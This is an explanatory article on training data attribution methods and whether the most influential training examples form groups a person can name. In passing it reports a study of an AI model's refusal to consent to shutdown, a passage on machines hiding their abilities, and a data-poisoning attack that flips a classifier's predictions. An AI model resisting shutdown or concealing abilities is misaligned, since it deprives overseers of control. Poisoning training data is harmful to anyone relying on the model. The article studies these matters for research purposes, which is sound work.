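# Whether the training examples that contribute most to a model behaviour form groups people can understand

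## What is assumed about the training examples that contribute most?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. They take a trained model, a behaviour and a training set, and give each example a score. Usually a person then sorts the examples by score, reads the top ones and describes what they have in common.

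Suppose a chatbot, asked how to treat a burn, tells the user to rub salt into it. An engineer scores every training example by its contribution to that answer and reads the ten highest, which are sarcastic replies from internet forums. She concludes that the model learned the answer from sarcastic forum posts and plans to add a sarcasm filter.

She may be right, but her conclusion goes well beyond what the ten scores show. She assumes that these few posts account for the answer, that they belong together, that sarcasm is what they have in common, and that sarcasm is why they contributed to the answer. Where she makes these assumptions depends on what the scores measure.

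### Contribution as a counterfactual

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it to predict each next piece of a text. The loss on an example measures how bad the prediction was. For language models, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient until the average loss is low.

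Attribution also requires a number that measures the behaviour under study, called the behaviour measure, φ. For the burn advice, φ could be the log-probability of the answer about salt. The prompt and answer together are called the query. The most common choice of φ is the loss on the query (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*), but any measure that varies smoothly with the parameters will work.

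Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the now standard definition of contribution from statistics into deep learning. The definition is counterfactual, based on how the model's prediction would change if a training example had not been there. The contribution of an example z is φ for the model trained with z minus φ for the model trained without it. A positive difference means that z promotes the behaviour, and a negative one means that z suppresses it.

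Doing this for every example in a large corpus would take too much compute, so researchers estimate each example's contribution instead. Even spot checks require a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining runs to validate its attributions.

### The influence function

Rather than deleting z, imagine a dial that gives its loss a little extra weight, ε, in the training average. Turn the dial slightly, let the parameters settle at their new best values, and note how fast φ moves. That rate is the influence score:

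score(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on z, and ∇ℓ(z) is its gradient. ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour measure, and ᵀ transposes it, turning a column into a row so that the whole product is a single number. H, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. All of these are evaluated at the trained parameters.

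At the minimum of the average loss, the gradient is zero. Extra weight ε on z adds ε∇ℓ(z) to the gradient, so the parameters must shift by some amount Δ that brings it back to zero: HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0, or Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Multiplying Δ by ∇φ gives the shift in φ. Removing z from a set of n examples means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is −score(z)/n.

Koh and Liang interpret the H⁻¹ term as the resistance of the other training examples. If z pushes the parameters in a direction that would sharply increase the loss on the other examples, the curvature in that direction is high and the H⁻¹ term reduces z's score. The score is reduced less if the loss on the other examples would barely change.

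For example, suppose the training set is 2, 4 and 9, the model is a single parameter θ, the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², and φ is θ. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 5. There, ∇φ is 1, H is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, which gives a score of 4. The predicted effect of removing 9 is (1/3)(5 − 9) = −1.33. The true effect is −2, because the mean falls from 5 to 3.

| Number removed | Influence score | Estimated change in the mean | Actual change |
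|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 9 | 4 | −1.33 | −2.00 |

The estimate gets the direction of every change right but the size wrong. As the weight on 9 changes, the mean follows the curve (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), while the formula follows the straight line tangent to it at ε = 0. The gap between them is large here because removing one number removes a third of the data. With a million numbers, it would be negligible.

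A known correction closes this gap. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of the formula for logistic regression that divides by one minus the example's leverage, which is roughly the example's share of the total curvature. Each of the three numbers has a share of one third, so the correction divides −1.33 by two thirds, which gives −2.

All three estimates are too small by the same factor, so the ranking is still correct, and a reader of top examples uses only the ranking. The factor is the same because every example has equal leverage on a mean. In most models leverage differs between examples, and the uncorrected formula underestimates the effect of high-leverage examples the most.

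For a large model, the obstacle is the size of H, the curvature table, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached models of 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer as independent of the others. Within a layer, it replaces the curvature table with two smaller ones, one summarising the signals that enter the layer and the other summarising the gradients that arrive at its output. It then re-measures the curvature along each axis that the two smaller tables define. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have about a million each. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older iterative methods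 and far faster, though they applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers.

### What the score estimates in a real network

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum, but neural networks rarely are. Developers stop training early, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and H may have no usable inverse. In practice, people replace H with a better-behaved related matrix and add a small constant, called the damping term, so that the inverse exists.

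Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the patched formula estimates. They trained several networks on images of handwritten digits, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change measured in three other ways. The estimates matched two of these measurements poorly. For a simple network, they had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.22 with further training from the finished parameters. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.02.

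The third route, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.81. It starts from the finished model and changes the weight on z, while penalising any change in the model's predictions on the training data and any large move of the parameters. The influence score is a good estimate of the result. It describes how this particular model would respond to a small change in the weight on z, but is a poor guide to what a different training run would have produced.

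Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a small network that had not converged. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Koh and Liang continued training from the trained parameters and checked only the 100 most influential examples, where the effects are largest.

Bae and colleagues argue that the nudge is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples, which seems fair. It gives less support to the engineer's sentence, because "It learned this from" is a claim about the model's history. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss events in that history such as a wholesale rearrangement of the model's internal representations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering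 the data.

### Other ways of scoring

The simplest alternative to influence functions, gradient similarity, leaves out H and multiplies the query's loss gradient by the training example's. A positive product means that a training step on the example would also lower the loss on the query. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up these products over snapshots saved during training, weighting each by the size of the training step at that point. The total estimates how much the loss on the query fell when the model trained on the example. Pruthi and colleagues prefer this to measuring the effect of removing an example, because deleting one of two identical copies may change nothing even if the pair mattered a great deal.

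TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, treats the network as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients, and averages over a few trained models. TrackStar, one of the methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested, estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

Datamodels score training examples by actually retraining the model on different subsets of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures. For each test picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which training pictures were present. The weight on each training picture is its score. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outputs. Training a large language model 300,000 times is impractical.

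Other scores are not based on training and measure only resemblance, either by shared words (usually with the search formula BM25) or by closeness in a model's internal states.

These families produce different lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same source of information, such as gradients or word overlap, agreed moderately in their rankings. Agreement between methods that used different sources was low and varied with the task. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that no method performed best on every task. So "the top examples" always means the top examples under some score, and the engineer might have had ten different posts to interpret under a different one.

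### Four claims in one

Suppose the score is sound. The assumption behind the reading is that high-scoring examples form a group united by a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and recognise in new examples, and that this concept explains the behaviour. It breaks into four claims that experiments can test separately:

1. The top examples are **few**: a small part of the training set accounts for the behaviour.
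2. They are **alike**.
3. A person can **name** the likeness.
4. The named property is the **reason** they are influential.

All four assumptions can hold at once. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then made errors on many children in the test set. For one such error, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error and the fourth pushed against it. Koh and Liang also calculated how the effect depended on each recorded feature of the patients, and the "child" marker contributed a large part of it. So the most influential examples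 were few and similar, anyone could name what they shared, and that shared feature explained the error. But the conditions were very favourable, because Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves and the model had only 127 input features.

People state the claim that the examples are few less often than the other claims. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that a specific behaviour can be traced to a specific set of training examples, and points out the unspoken condition that this set is small compared with the corpus. The paper drops that condition and measures how densely the examples in the whole training set surround a test question.

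For large language models, the condition holds only loosely. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, but that the influence is still diffuse. If one example in ten thousand mattered, a corpus of a billion examples would still contain 100,000 that did, and the engineer read ten. Even if those ten were alike, and she correctly described what they had in common and why they were influential, deleting them might not change anything a user would notice.

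The few training examples that contribute most can also be unlike one another. Koh and Liang searched 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish for the training images that most helped a network to recognise a certain fish. Some of the most helpful were dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish. Even if such a mixed set accounted for nearly all the influence, it would not be a group in any ordinary sense. A high score does not guarantee resemblance, although there are mathematical reasons to expect high-scoring examples to resemble one another more often than they did here.

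The same paper's attack on that network shows that training examples can be alike in a way no one can name. Koh and Liang altered training photographs by amounts too small to see, calculating each change to make the network misread one chosen test image. With ten altered photographs per target, they flipped the prediction on all but one of 591 test images that the network had previously got right. The ten photographs share an important effect on the network, which is to shift its internal features towards the same error, but a person looking through them would see ordinary dogs and fish. Cases this stark are presumably rare in natural data, since Koh and Liang created the hidden likeness on purpose.

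That leaves the step from naming a group of examples to explaining why they contribute. A name is so easy to find that people may mistake it for the reason. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes a simple case in which a person sees red, round examples and thinks the colour matters, when the model is using the shape. Sindlinger and colleagues raise the same worry about influence scores, since a training example may score highly because it shares with the query a different feature that tends to accompany the feature of interest.

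It is hard to tell why training passages rank highly just by reading them, as a well-known list from Grosse and colleagues shows. Their query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", and little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, a man close to death in a desert, and a quarrel among the organs of a chronically ill body. Grosse and colleagues interpret the common theme as the wish to go on living or operating. That is plausible, but all three are also dramatic scenes of distress, and the ranking doesn't show which of these properties produced the scores.

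The engineer is in the same position with the forum posts. They are sarcastic, but they are probably also short, informal and full of confident bad advice, and any of these traits could have led to the model's advice about salt. To test whether sarcasm was responsible, she would need to remove sarcastic posts from the training data, including ones that were never on her list, then retrain the model and see whether the advice goes away. If the confident bad advice was responsible instead, a sarcasm filter would delete many harmless jokes and keep all the quack remedies that were meant sincerely.

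## Why would the top examples resemble one another?

The top examples all scored highly against the same query, so if a high score means that an example resembles the query, they should also resemble one another. This argument can fail because an example can score highly without resembling the query much, and because two examples can each resemble the query without resembling each other.

### What a score compares

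The argument is easiest to check in the last layer of a model, where the gradient has a simple form. This layer takes the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers x, and multiplies it by a table of weights to give each possible answer a raw score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p. If y is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer, the model's error is y − p, which is how far each probability is below or above its target.

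With the same logarithmic loss as before, the gradient for the weight that links feature j to answer k is −(yₖ − pₖ)xⱼ. To compare two examples by gradient similarity, multiply their gradients weight by weight and add up the results. Every term contains one product of errors and one product of features, so the sum splits into two factors:

gradient product = (y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

The score has two factors, the similarity of the representations and the similarity of the errors. A training example gets a high positive score if the model represents it much like the query and also makes the same kind of mistake on both.

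A language model's possible answers are all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. The error factor is then large mainly when the same token comes next in both texts and the model gave it too little probability both times. So ranking texts by the last layer alone would tend to put those that share words with the query at the top. Grosse and colleagues saw such overlap in their smaller model even though they scored only inner layers.

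The same split applies to the inner layers because, as Sindlinger and colleagues explain, the gradient of a linear layer is the layer's input times the error signal that training passes back to it. For a whole text, though, the gradient adds up contributions from every position. The product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of positions, one from each text, and a single well-matched pair can account for most of the score.

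Influence functions also include the inverse curvature, H⁻¹. If the curvature is positive in every direction, H⁻¹ is the product of two identical factors, and each factor rescales one of the gradients. The score is then the dot product of the two rescaled gradients, in which directions of high curvature count for less. The points below about lengths and angles therefore apply to influence functions too, using the rescaled gradients.

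### Large errors outrank close matches

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats and dogs. The query is a photograph of a cat, to which the model gives a 60% probability of "cat", so its error is (0.4, −0.4). Here are three training photographs that the model might have seen:

| Training photograph | Label | Probability of "cat" | Error | Error factor with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | cat | 0.99 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.008 |
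| Odd-looking cat | cat | 0.10 | (0.9, −0.9) | 0.72 |
| Ordinary cat, mislabelled | dog | 0.90 | (−0.9, 0.9) | −0.72 |

If all three have representations equally similar to the query's, the mislabelled cat and the odd-looking cat each have ninety times the influence of the typical one, but the mislabelled cat's influence is in the opposite direction from the other two. Even if the odd-looking cat's representation were only a tenth as similar to the query's, it would still have nine times the typical cat's influence.

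A model that has learned an example well has a gradient close to zero on it, so ranked lists favour hard, odd and mislabelled examples. Removing one typical cat example from the training set would change the model very little, even though the typical examples together may account for most of what it has learned about cats.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured the extent of this effect. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and a small neural network on photographs of objects, then found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images. For the digits, only 2,704 different training examples ranked as the most helpful for at least one test image. On average, the model gave these examples' own labels a probability of 0.17. Because the same few unusual examples ranked first for many different test images, they could hardly explain what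 was particular to any one image.

### Limiting an example's overall effect

Barshan and colleagues suggest that this happens because an influence score does not limit how much an example can change the rest of the model. An outlier that changes the parameters a lot will affect many predictions. They therefore asked which example could change the query's loss the most if the total change in the model had to stay below some limit.

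Extra weight ε on example z moves the parameters by a distance of ε‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)‖, where the double bars mean length. To keep that distance below δ, ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)‖. The effect on the query is ε times the influence score, so the best example is the one with the largest value of

|score(z)| / ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)‖

A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of its parameters, and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. Both versions rank by the cosine of an angle, so the length of the arrow no longer affects the ranking. The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

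| Ranking | Different top examples, digits | Mean probability of their labels | Different top examples, photographs | Mean probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| RelatIF, parameters limited | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| RelatIF, losses limited | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

The RelatIF examples are far more typical and more specific to each query, and they still affect the model's performance on it. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example and retrained the model. Removing the top influence-function example raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, and removing the top example from RelatIF with limited parameters raised it by 0.0084. The difference is well within the margin of error. Removing the training digit nearest to the test digit raised the loss by 0.0048.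 The side effects on the rest of the training set were about eleven times smaller with RelatIF than with influence functions.

Another of their experiments shows how much the ranking method affects which examples a reader sees. They trained a network to guess the language of a surname, and scored examples using only its last layer. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the top six influence-function examples, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Jugai, were all Russian names that the model took for Japanese. The names on the RelatIF list, including Gasyukov, Tzarakov and Haryukov, all ended in "kov".

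Barshan and colleagues consider the names ending in "kov" the more intuitive explanation. Most people would probably agree, though the paper includes no user study. The names ending in "kov" presumably share a representation. The misclassified names also form a group, but what they share is an error, so someone who read Tokovoi, Nasikan and Jugai without the model's predictions would have trouble saying what they had in common beyond being Russian.

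RelatIF ranks examples by how specific their effect on the query is, so its top examples may not be the ones with the largest effect. An engineer looking for bad data may need the outliers that RelatIF ranks lower, and Barshan and colleagues accept that she might want to see a list ranked by size of effect as well.

### Scoring by direction alone

Many recent methods use unit normalisation, which is closely related to RelatIF. They divide each gradient by its length, often after rescaling for curvature, so the score is the cosine between the two gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) does this to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which measures influence by how two examples' losses vary together, converts its covariances to correlations for a similar reason.

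Ranking passages by cosines instead of plain gradient products can improve the results substantially. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and searched 365 million web passages for those that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to factual prompts. To check the results, they trained the model for one more step on each top passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average gain was 1.95% with cosines and 0.04% with plain gradient products, which had often put long, irrelevant passages at the top.

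This surprised Chang and colleagues, because normalisation penalises examples with large overall effects, some of which should also have large effects on the query. They concluded that normalisation removes noise.

Part of that noise comes from length. Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so long passages tend to have large gradients. Averaging over tokens can reverse the bias. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports that in a fine-tuned model, examples with longer answers had smaller gradients, as expected with an averaged loss. Cosine similarity is the same whether the method adds or averages the token gradients.

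But normalisation favours very short texts. Suppose a passage has n tokens whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, and one of them points in the same direction as the query's gradient. The cosine between the passage's gradient and the query's is then 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.05 for 400. A single mention of Buenos Aires therefore adds ten times as much to the shorter text's score. Sindlinger and colleagues give this explanation for the many fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." in their lists for factual queries. If the engineer's tool normalises gradients, the forum posts about burns may also have reached her top ten partly because they were short.

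Even a long text can have a gradient that points clearly in one direction if it is repetitive, because each repetition pushes the model the same way. When the model in Chang and colleagues' study answered a prompt with "English", one of the top passages consisted almost entirely of a repeated notice that an entry was available only in certain languages, including English.

Outliers also turn up in image models. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) compares the top ten training images that two methods returned for one test image. Influence functions returned many atypical images, while gradient cosines returned images that looked like the test image. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that highly influential images are often "parameter outliers". One test image is weak evidence, but the finding fits what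 Barshan and colleagues measured over thousands.

Bacha and George chose gradient cosines partly because the method had done well, in an earlier comparison, on tests of whether the top examples belong to the same class as the query. That choice is sensible for producing readable explanations, but it also means that when the top examples resemble one another, some of the resemblance comes from the choice of method.

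### Close to the query, far from each other

Normalisation deals with examples that score highly through size alone. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining top examples are close to one another. Suppose two of them, a and b, each have a cosine of c with the query. Scale both gradients to length one and split each into a part along the query's gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. The parts along the query have length c, so they contribute c² to the cosine between a and b. The remainders have length √(1 − c²), and contribute (1 − c²) times the cosine between them, r:

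cos(a, b) = c² + (1 − c²)r

Since r can be anything from −1 to 1, the cosine between the two examples can be anything from 2c² − 1 to 1.

| Cosine of each with the query | Lowest possible cosine between them | Expected cosine if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.90 |
| 0.71 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | −0.82 | 0.09 |

Two examples that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the query must be alike, but at 0.71 they may have nothing in common. For example, the gradient for the burn advice might have two equal parts, one for mentioning salt and one for treating burns. A recipe for salted fish could match the salt part, and a first-aid leaflet the burns part. Each would then have a cosine of 0.71 with the query and 0 with the other.

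The similarities within a list are slightly more constrained than those within a pair, because ten directions can't all oppose one another. If ten examples each have a cosine of 0.3 with the query, the average cosine between them can't fall below about −0.01. If the parts of their directions not shared with the query are unrelated, the average will be about 0.09. An average of 0.09 is far above chance, since two random directions in the 65,536 dimensions to which Chang and colleagues compress their gradients typically have a cosine of about 0.004 in magnitude. A clustering program might well detect such a weak similarity, but a person reading the ten texts probably wouldn't.

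So a lot depends on how high the cosines are in practice. Papers that rank by cosine tend to report how often the top examples are relevant, not the cosines themselves. The nearest available figures come from Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took five question sets, on subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and rewrote each in seven answer formats, such as true/false or four-option multiple choice. They compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets, in eight models.

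The average cosine similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with different questions but the same type of answer format, and about 0 between datasets with the same questions but different types of format.

These figures describe whole datasets, so the top examples for a query should match it more closely than average. But Kim and colleagues corrected the cosines upwards to remove noise in individual gradients, so two single examples would typically have a cosine below 0.4. If top examples had a cosine of 0.4 with the query, the cosine between two of them could be as low as −0.68, and would be 0.16 if their remainders were unrelated. At that level, there is little mathematical reason to expect the top examples to form a tight group, and any strong likeness between them has to come from something they share beyond their match with the query.

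### Alike to the model, alike to a person

Examples can have closely grouped gradients without looking like a group to a reader. Someone sorting Kim and colleagues' questions by hand would probably put the mathematics together and the general knowledge together, but the gradients clustered by the form of the answer. Shared answer words can't directly explain this, because Kim and colleagues left out the layers that convert words to numbers and back.

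It seems reasonable to expect a paraphrase to change a model in much the same way as the original text, and *Select or Project?* (2026) uses this expectation to test attribution methods. But *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) found little relation between similarity of meaning and similarity of gradients in 500 pairs of sentences. It measured similarity of meaning by the closeness of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to place similar texts near each other, and this is only a stand-in for a person's judgement.

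Such a mismatch can arise from the two factors in the gradient product. Most readers would see no connection between a sentence about a nurse who cut herself and one about a minister who blamed herself. But if the model was unsure of the word "herself" in both, and represented the words before it similarly, the two sentences would have similar gradients. A second sentence about the nurse's injury, in words the model already predicted well, would have almost no gradient.

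## What do people see when they read the top examples?

People who read top examples have reported groups that share words, a topic, a task or a format, and the same list often fits more than one description. The best-known reports date from 2017 to 2024 and cover models that are old by late-2026 standards. Some later findings suggest different interpretations of the same lists.

In an early example, Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on the same photographs of dogs and fish. One was an image network with only its last layer retrained. The other was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which here compared photographs pixel by pixel. Both recognised the same test photograph of a fish.

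For the pixel-based classifier, a training photograph had less influence the more its pixels differed from the test photograph's. Photographs of fish that were close in pixels mostly helped the prediction, and photographs of dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less for the network, and photographs of either animal could help or hurt. Koh and Liang looked at the two most helpful photographs for each classifier and concluded that the network had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the pixel-based classifier had matched photographs superficially.

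Four pictures for one prediction are too few to be more than an illustration. Still, two models gave the same correct answer with different top examples, so a group of top examples reflects how one particular model reached its answer.

In another of Koh and Liang's examples, a model tells handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a 7, because the two images were very different by the model's measure of similarity. Most readers would expect every training 7 to help, and Koh and Liang got that incorrect result when they left the curvature term out of the formula.

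### Which texts reach the reader

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from completing simple facts to writing code, solving word problems and playing a hostile AI. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated the scores for the pretrained models. The scores therefore concern how the pretrained model became able to give a response, and can't explain why the fine-tuned assistant preferred that response to another.

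The training texts were passages of 512 tokens, and Grosse and colleagues chose which ones to score in two ways. In the first, they ranked passages by the words they shared with the query, giving rare words more weight, and scored only the top 10,000. This takes little compute, but every candidate then shares words with the query, whether or not shared words matter to the model. In the second, they scored at least 10 million unfiltered passages, handling many queries at once to reduce the compute needed for each. These passages were still only a fraction of the training data.

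Before choosing which passages to show, Grosse and colleagues also removed those whose influence came from very few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked a passage as spurious if the square root of the sum of its squared token scores was more than two thirds of the sum of their absolute values. If k tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio of these two quantities is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The rule therefore removes passages whose influence comes mostly from one or two tokens.

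Grosse and colleagues say they don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real influence. If the influence is real, the rule removes some of the best evidence against the idea that top examples are understandable.

Influence was concentrated, but spread across more than a handful of passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the five million passages (50,000) held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude and suspect that it understates the concentration, because the total includes small positive scores that negative ones would cancel.

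Individual scores were small too. On their scale, one more copy of a passage with a score of 1 would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. A score of 0.1 would make it about 10% more likely. For the eight queries they plotted in the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. If a completion had a probability of one in a billion and the effects added up, it would take about 200 passages with a score of 0.1 to account for it.

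Famous quotations produced the most uniform groups. When the query was a passage from the Gettysburg Address or the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top 100 passages all contained nearly the same text. A group can be this easy to recognize even when each member contributes almost nothing. The top passage for the *Anna Karenina* query, a book review that quotes the opening, scored only 0.009.

### From shared words to shared themes

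The most striking pattern was a change with model size. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes for other queries as for the refusal to be shut down:

| Query | Passage shown for the 810-million model | Score | Passage shown for the 52-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to trade safety for helpfulness | A comment with the phrase "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives | 0.126 |
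| Word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator | 0.411 | A worked explanation of averages among friends | 0.081 |
| Joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | 2.570 | A satire on Brexit | 0.096 |
| Plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated | 0.910 | An article on machines that might hide their abilities | 0.075 |

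Some of these passages did not score highest. For the large model, the paperclip passage ranked fourth and the passage about friends ranked second, behind a solution to a trigonometry problem. For the small model's clips list, Grosse and colleagues skipped five passages that just repeated words such as "add". The table may therefore make the lists look somewhat tidier than they were.

The joke biography provides better evidence, because Grosse and colleagues describe the top 50 passages. For the small model, all 50 contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", but had no deeper connection to it. The large model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

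Queries about simple facts fit the pattern less well. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed to answer, even for the small model.

Translation is a stronger test of whether the larger models respond to more than shared words. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about what water is made of. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and rescored the same English passages. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Shared words can hardly explain this, though the test covered only two queries.

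Even for the same model and query, how the top passages resemble the query also depends on which layers the score covers. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle third of the layers, the top passages tended to be related to the query by theme. When they counted only the lower or upper third, the passages had words in common with the query. For the inflation query, the top passage for the middle layers discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer.

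### The order of the words

Grosse and colleagues also found a pattern that surprised them when they read the top passages for one query, the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington. The passages consistently contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by Washington's name. A reader would probably describe them as passages about Washington being the first president, without mentioning the order.

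To test whether the order of name and description mattered, the researchers invented facts that the model could not already know, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote many versions of each sentence and computed an influence score for every version. Rewording made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. The score fell sharply when the name came first. Removing the description from the reversed sentence had essentially no further effect, so the remaining score came from the name alone.

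The same happened with translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the Mandarin first, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model builds its representation of earlier words starting in the lower layers, and works out the details of the next word in the upper layers. Training on a text that begins with Washington's name would therefore change different parts of the model from those that produce the name at the end of a sentence.

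This experiment reveals more than reading the passages does, because it changes one property of a text at a time. It shows that "about the first president" does not fully describe what made the passages score highly. But it measures influence scores, not the results of training on the sentences, and Grosse and colleagues accept that full training might transfer knowledge between word orders in ways that influence functions do not capture.

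### Facts and procedures

The top examples for larger models may have something more specific in common than a theme. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple mathematics by retrieving answers or by applying methods they have learned. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million passages of training text for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

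Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic and calculated the slopes of lines, and the larger one calculated slopes and solved linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores cover the whole worked answer. Before reading the top documents, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to reduce noise.

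They then looked for the answers in the top 500 documents for each question, using keywords, a larger language model (Command R+), and checks by hand. For the factual questions, they found the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller of the two models studied and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though they counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents.

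In a random sample of the 5 million documents, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500. The data therefore did contain some of the answers. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps. The contrast with factual questions is better supported for arithmetic than for these two tasks, where the sample may have contained few answers.

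The top documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the task. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues identified 20 relevant documents by hand, seven with computer code for the calculation and 13 with equations. At least one of these documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one.

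The slope documents are a memorable group, but they make up only a small part of the list. Twenty questions with 100 places each give 2,000 places for each model. The slope documents filled 38 of them (about 2%) for the smaller model and 51 (about 3%) for the larger one.

Command R+ applied labels more freely, so the size of the group depends heavily on who or what does the labelling. When it labelled the smaller model's top 500 documents for each question, it used the labels for code or mathematics that calculates the slope between two numbers about 4,100 times across 10,000 pairs of question and document. It also applied the label "reasoning traces" to almost every document, so Ruis and colleagues discarded that label.

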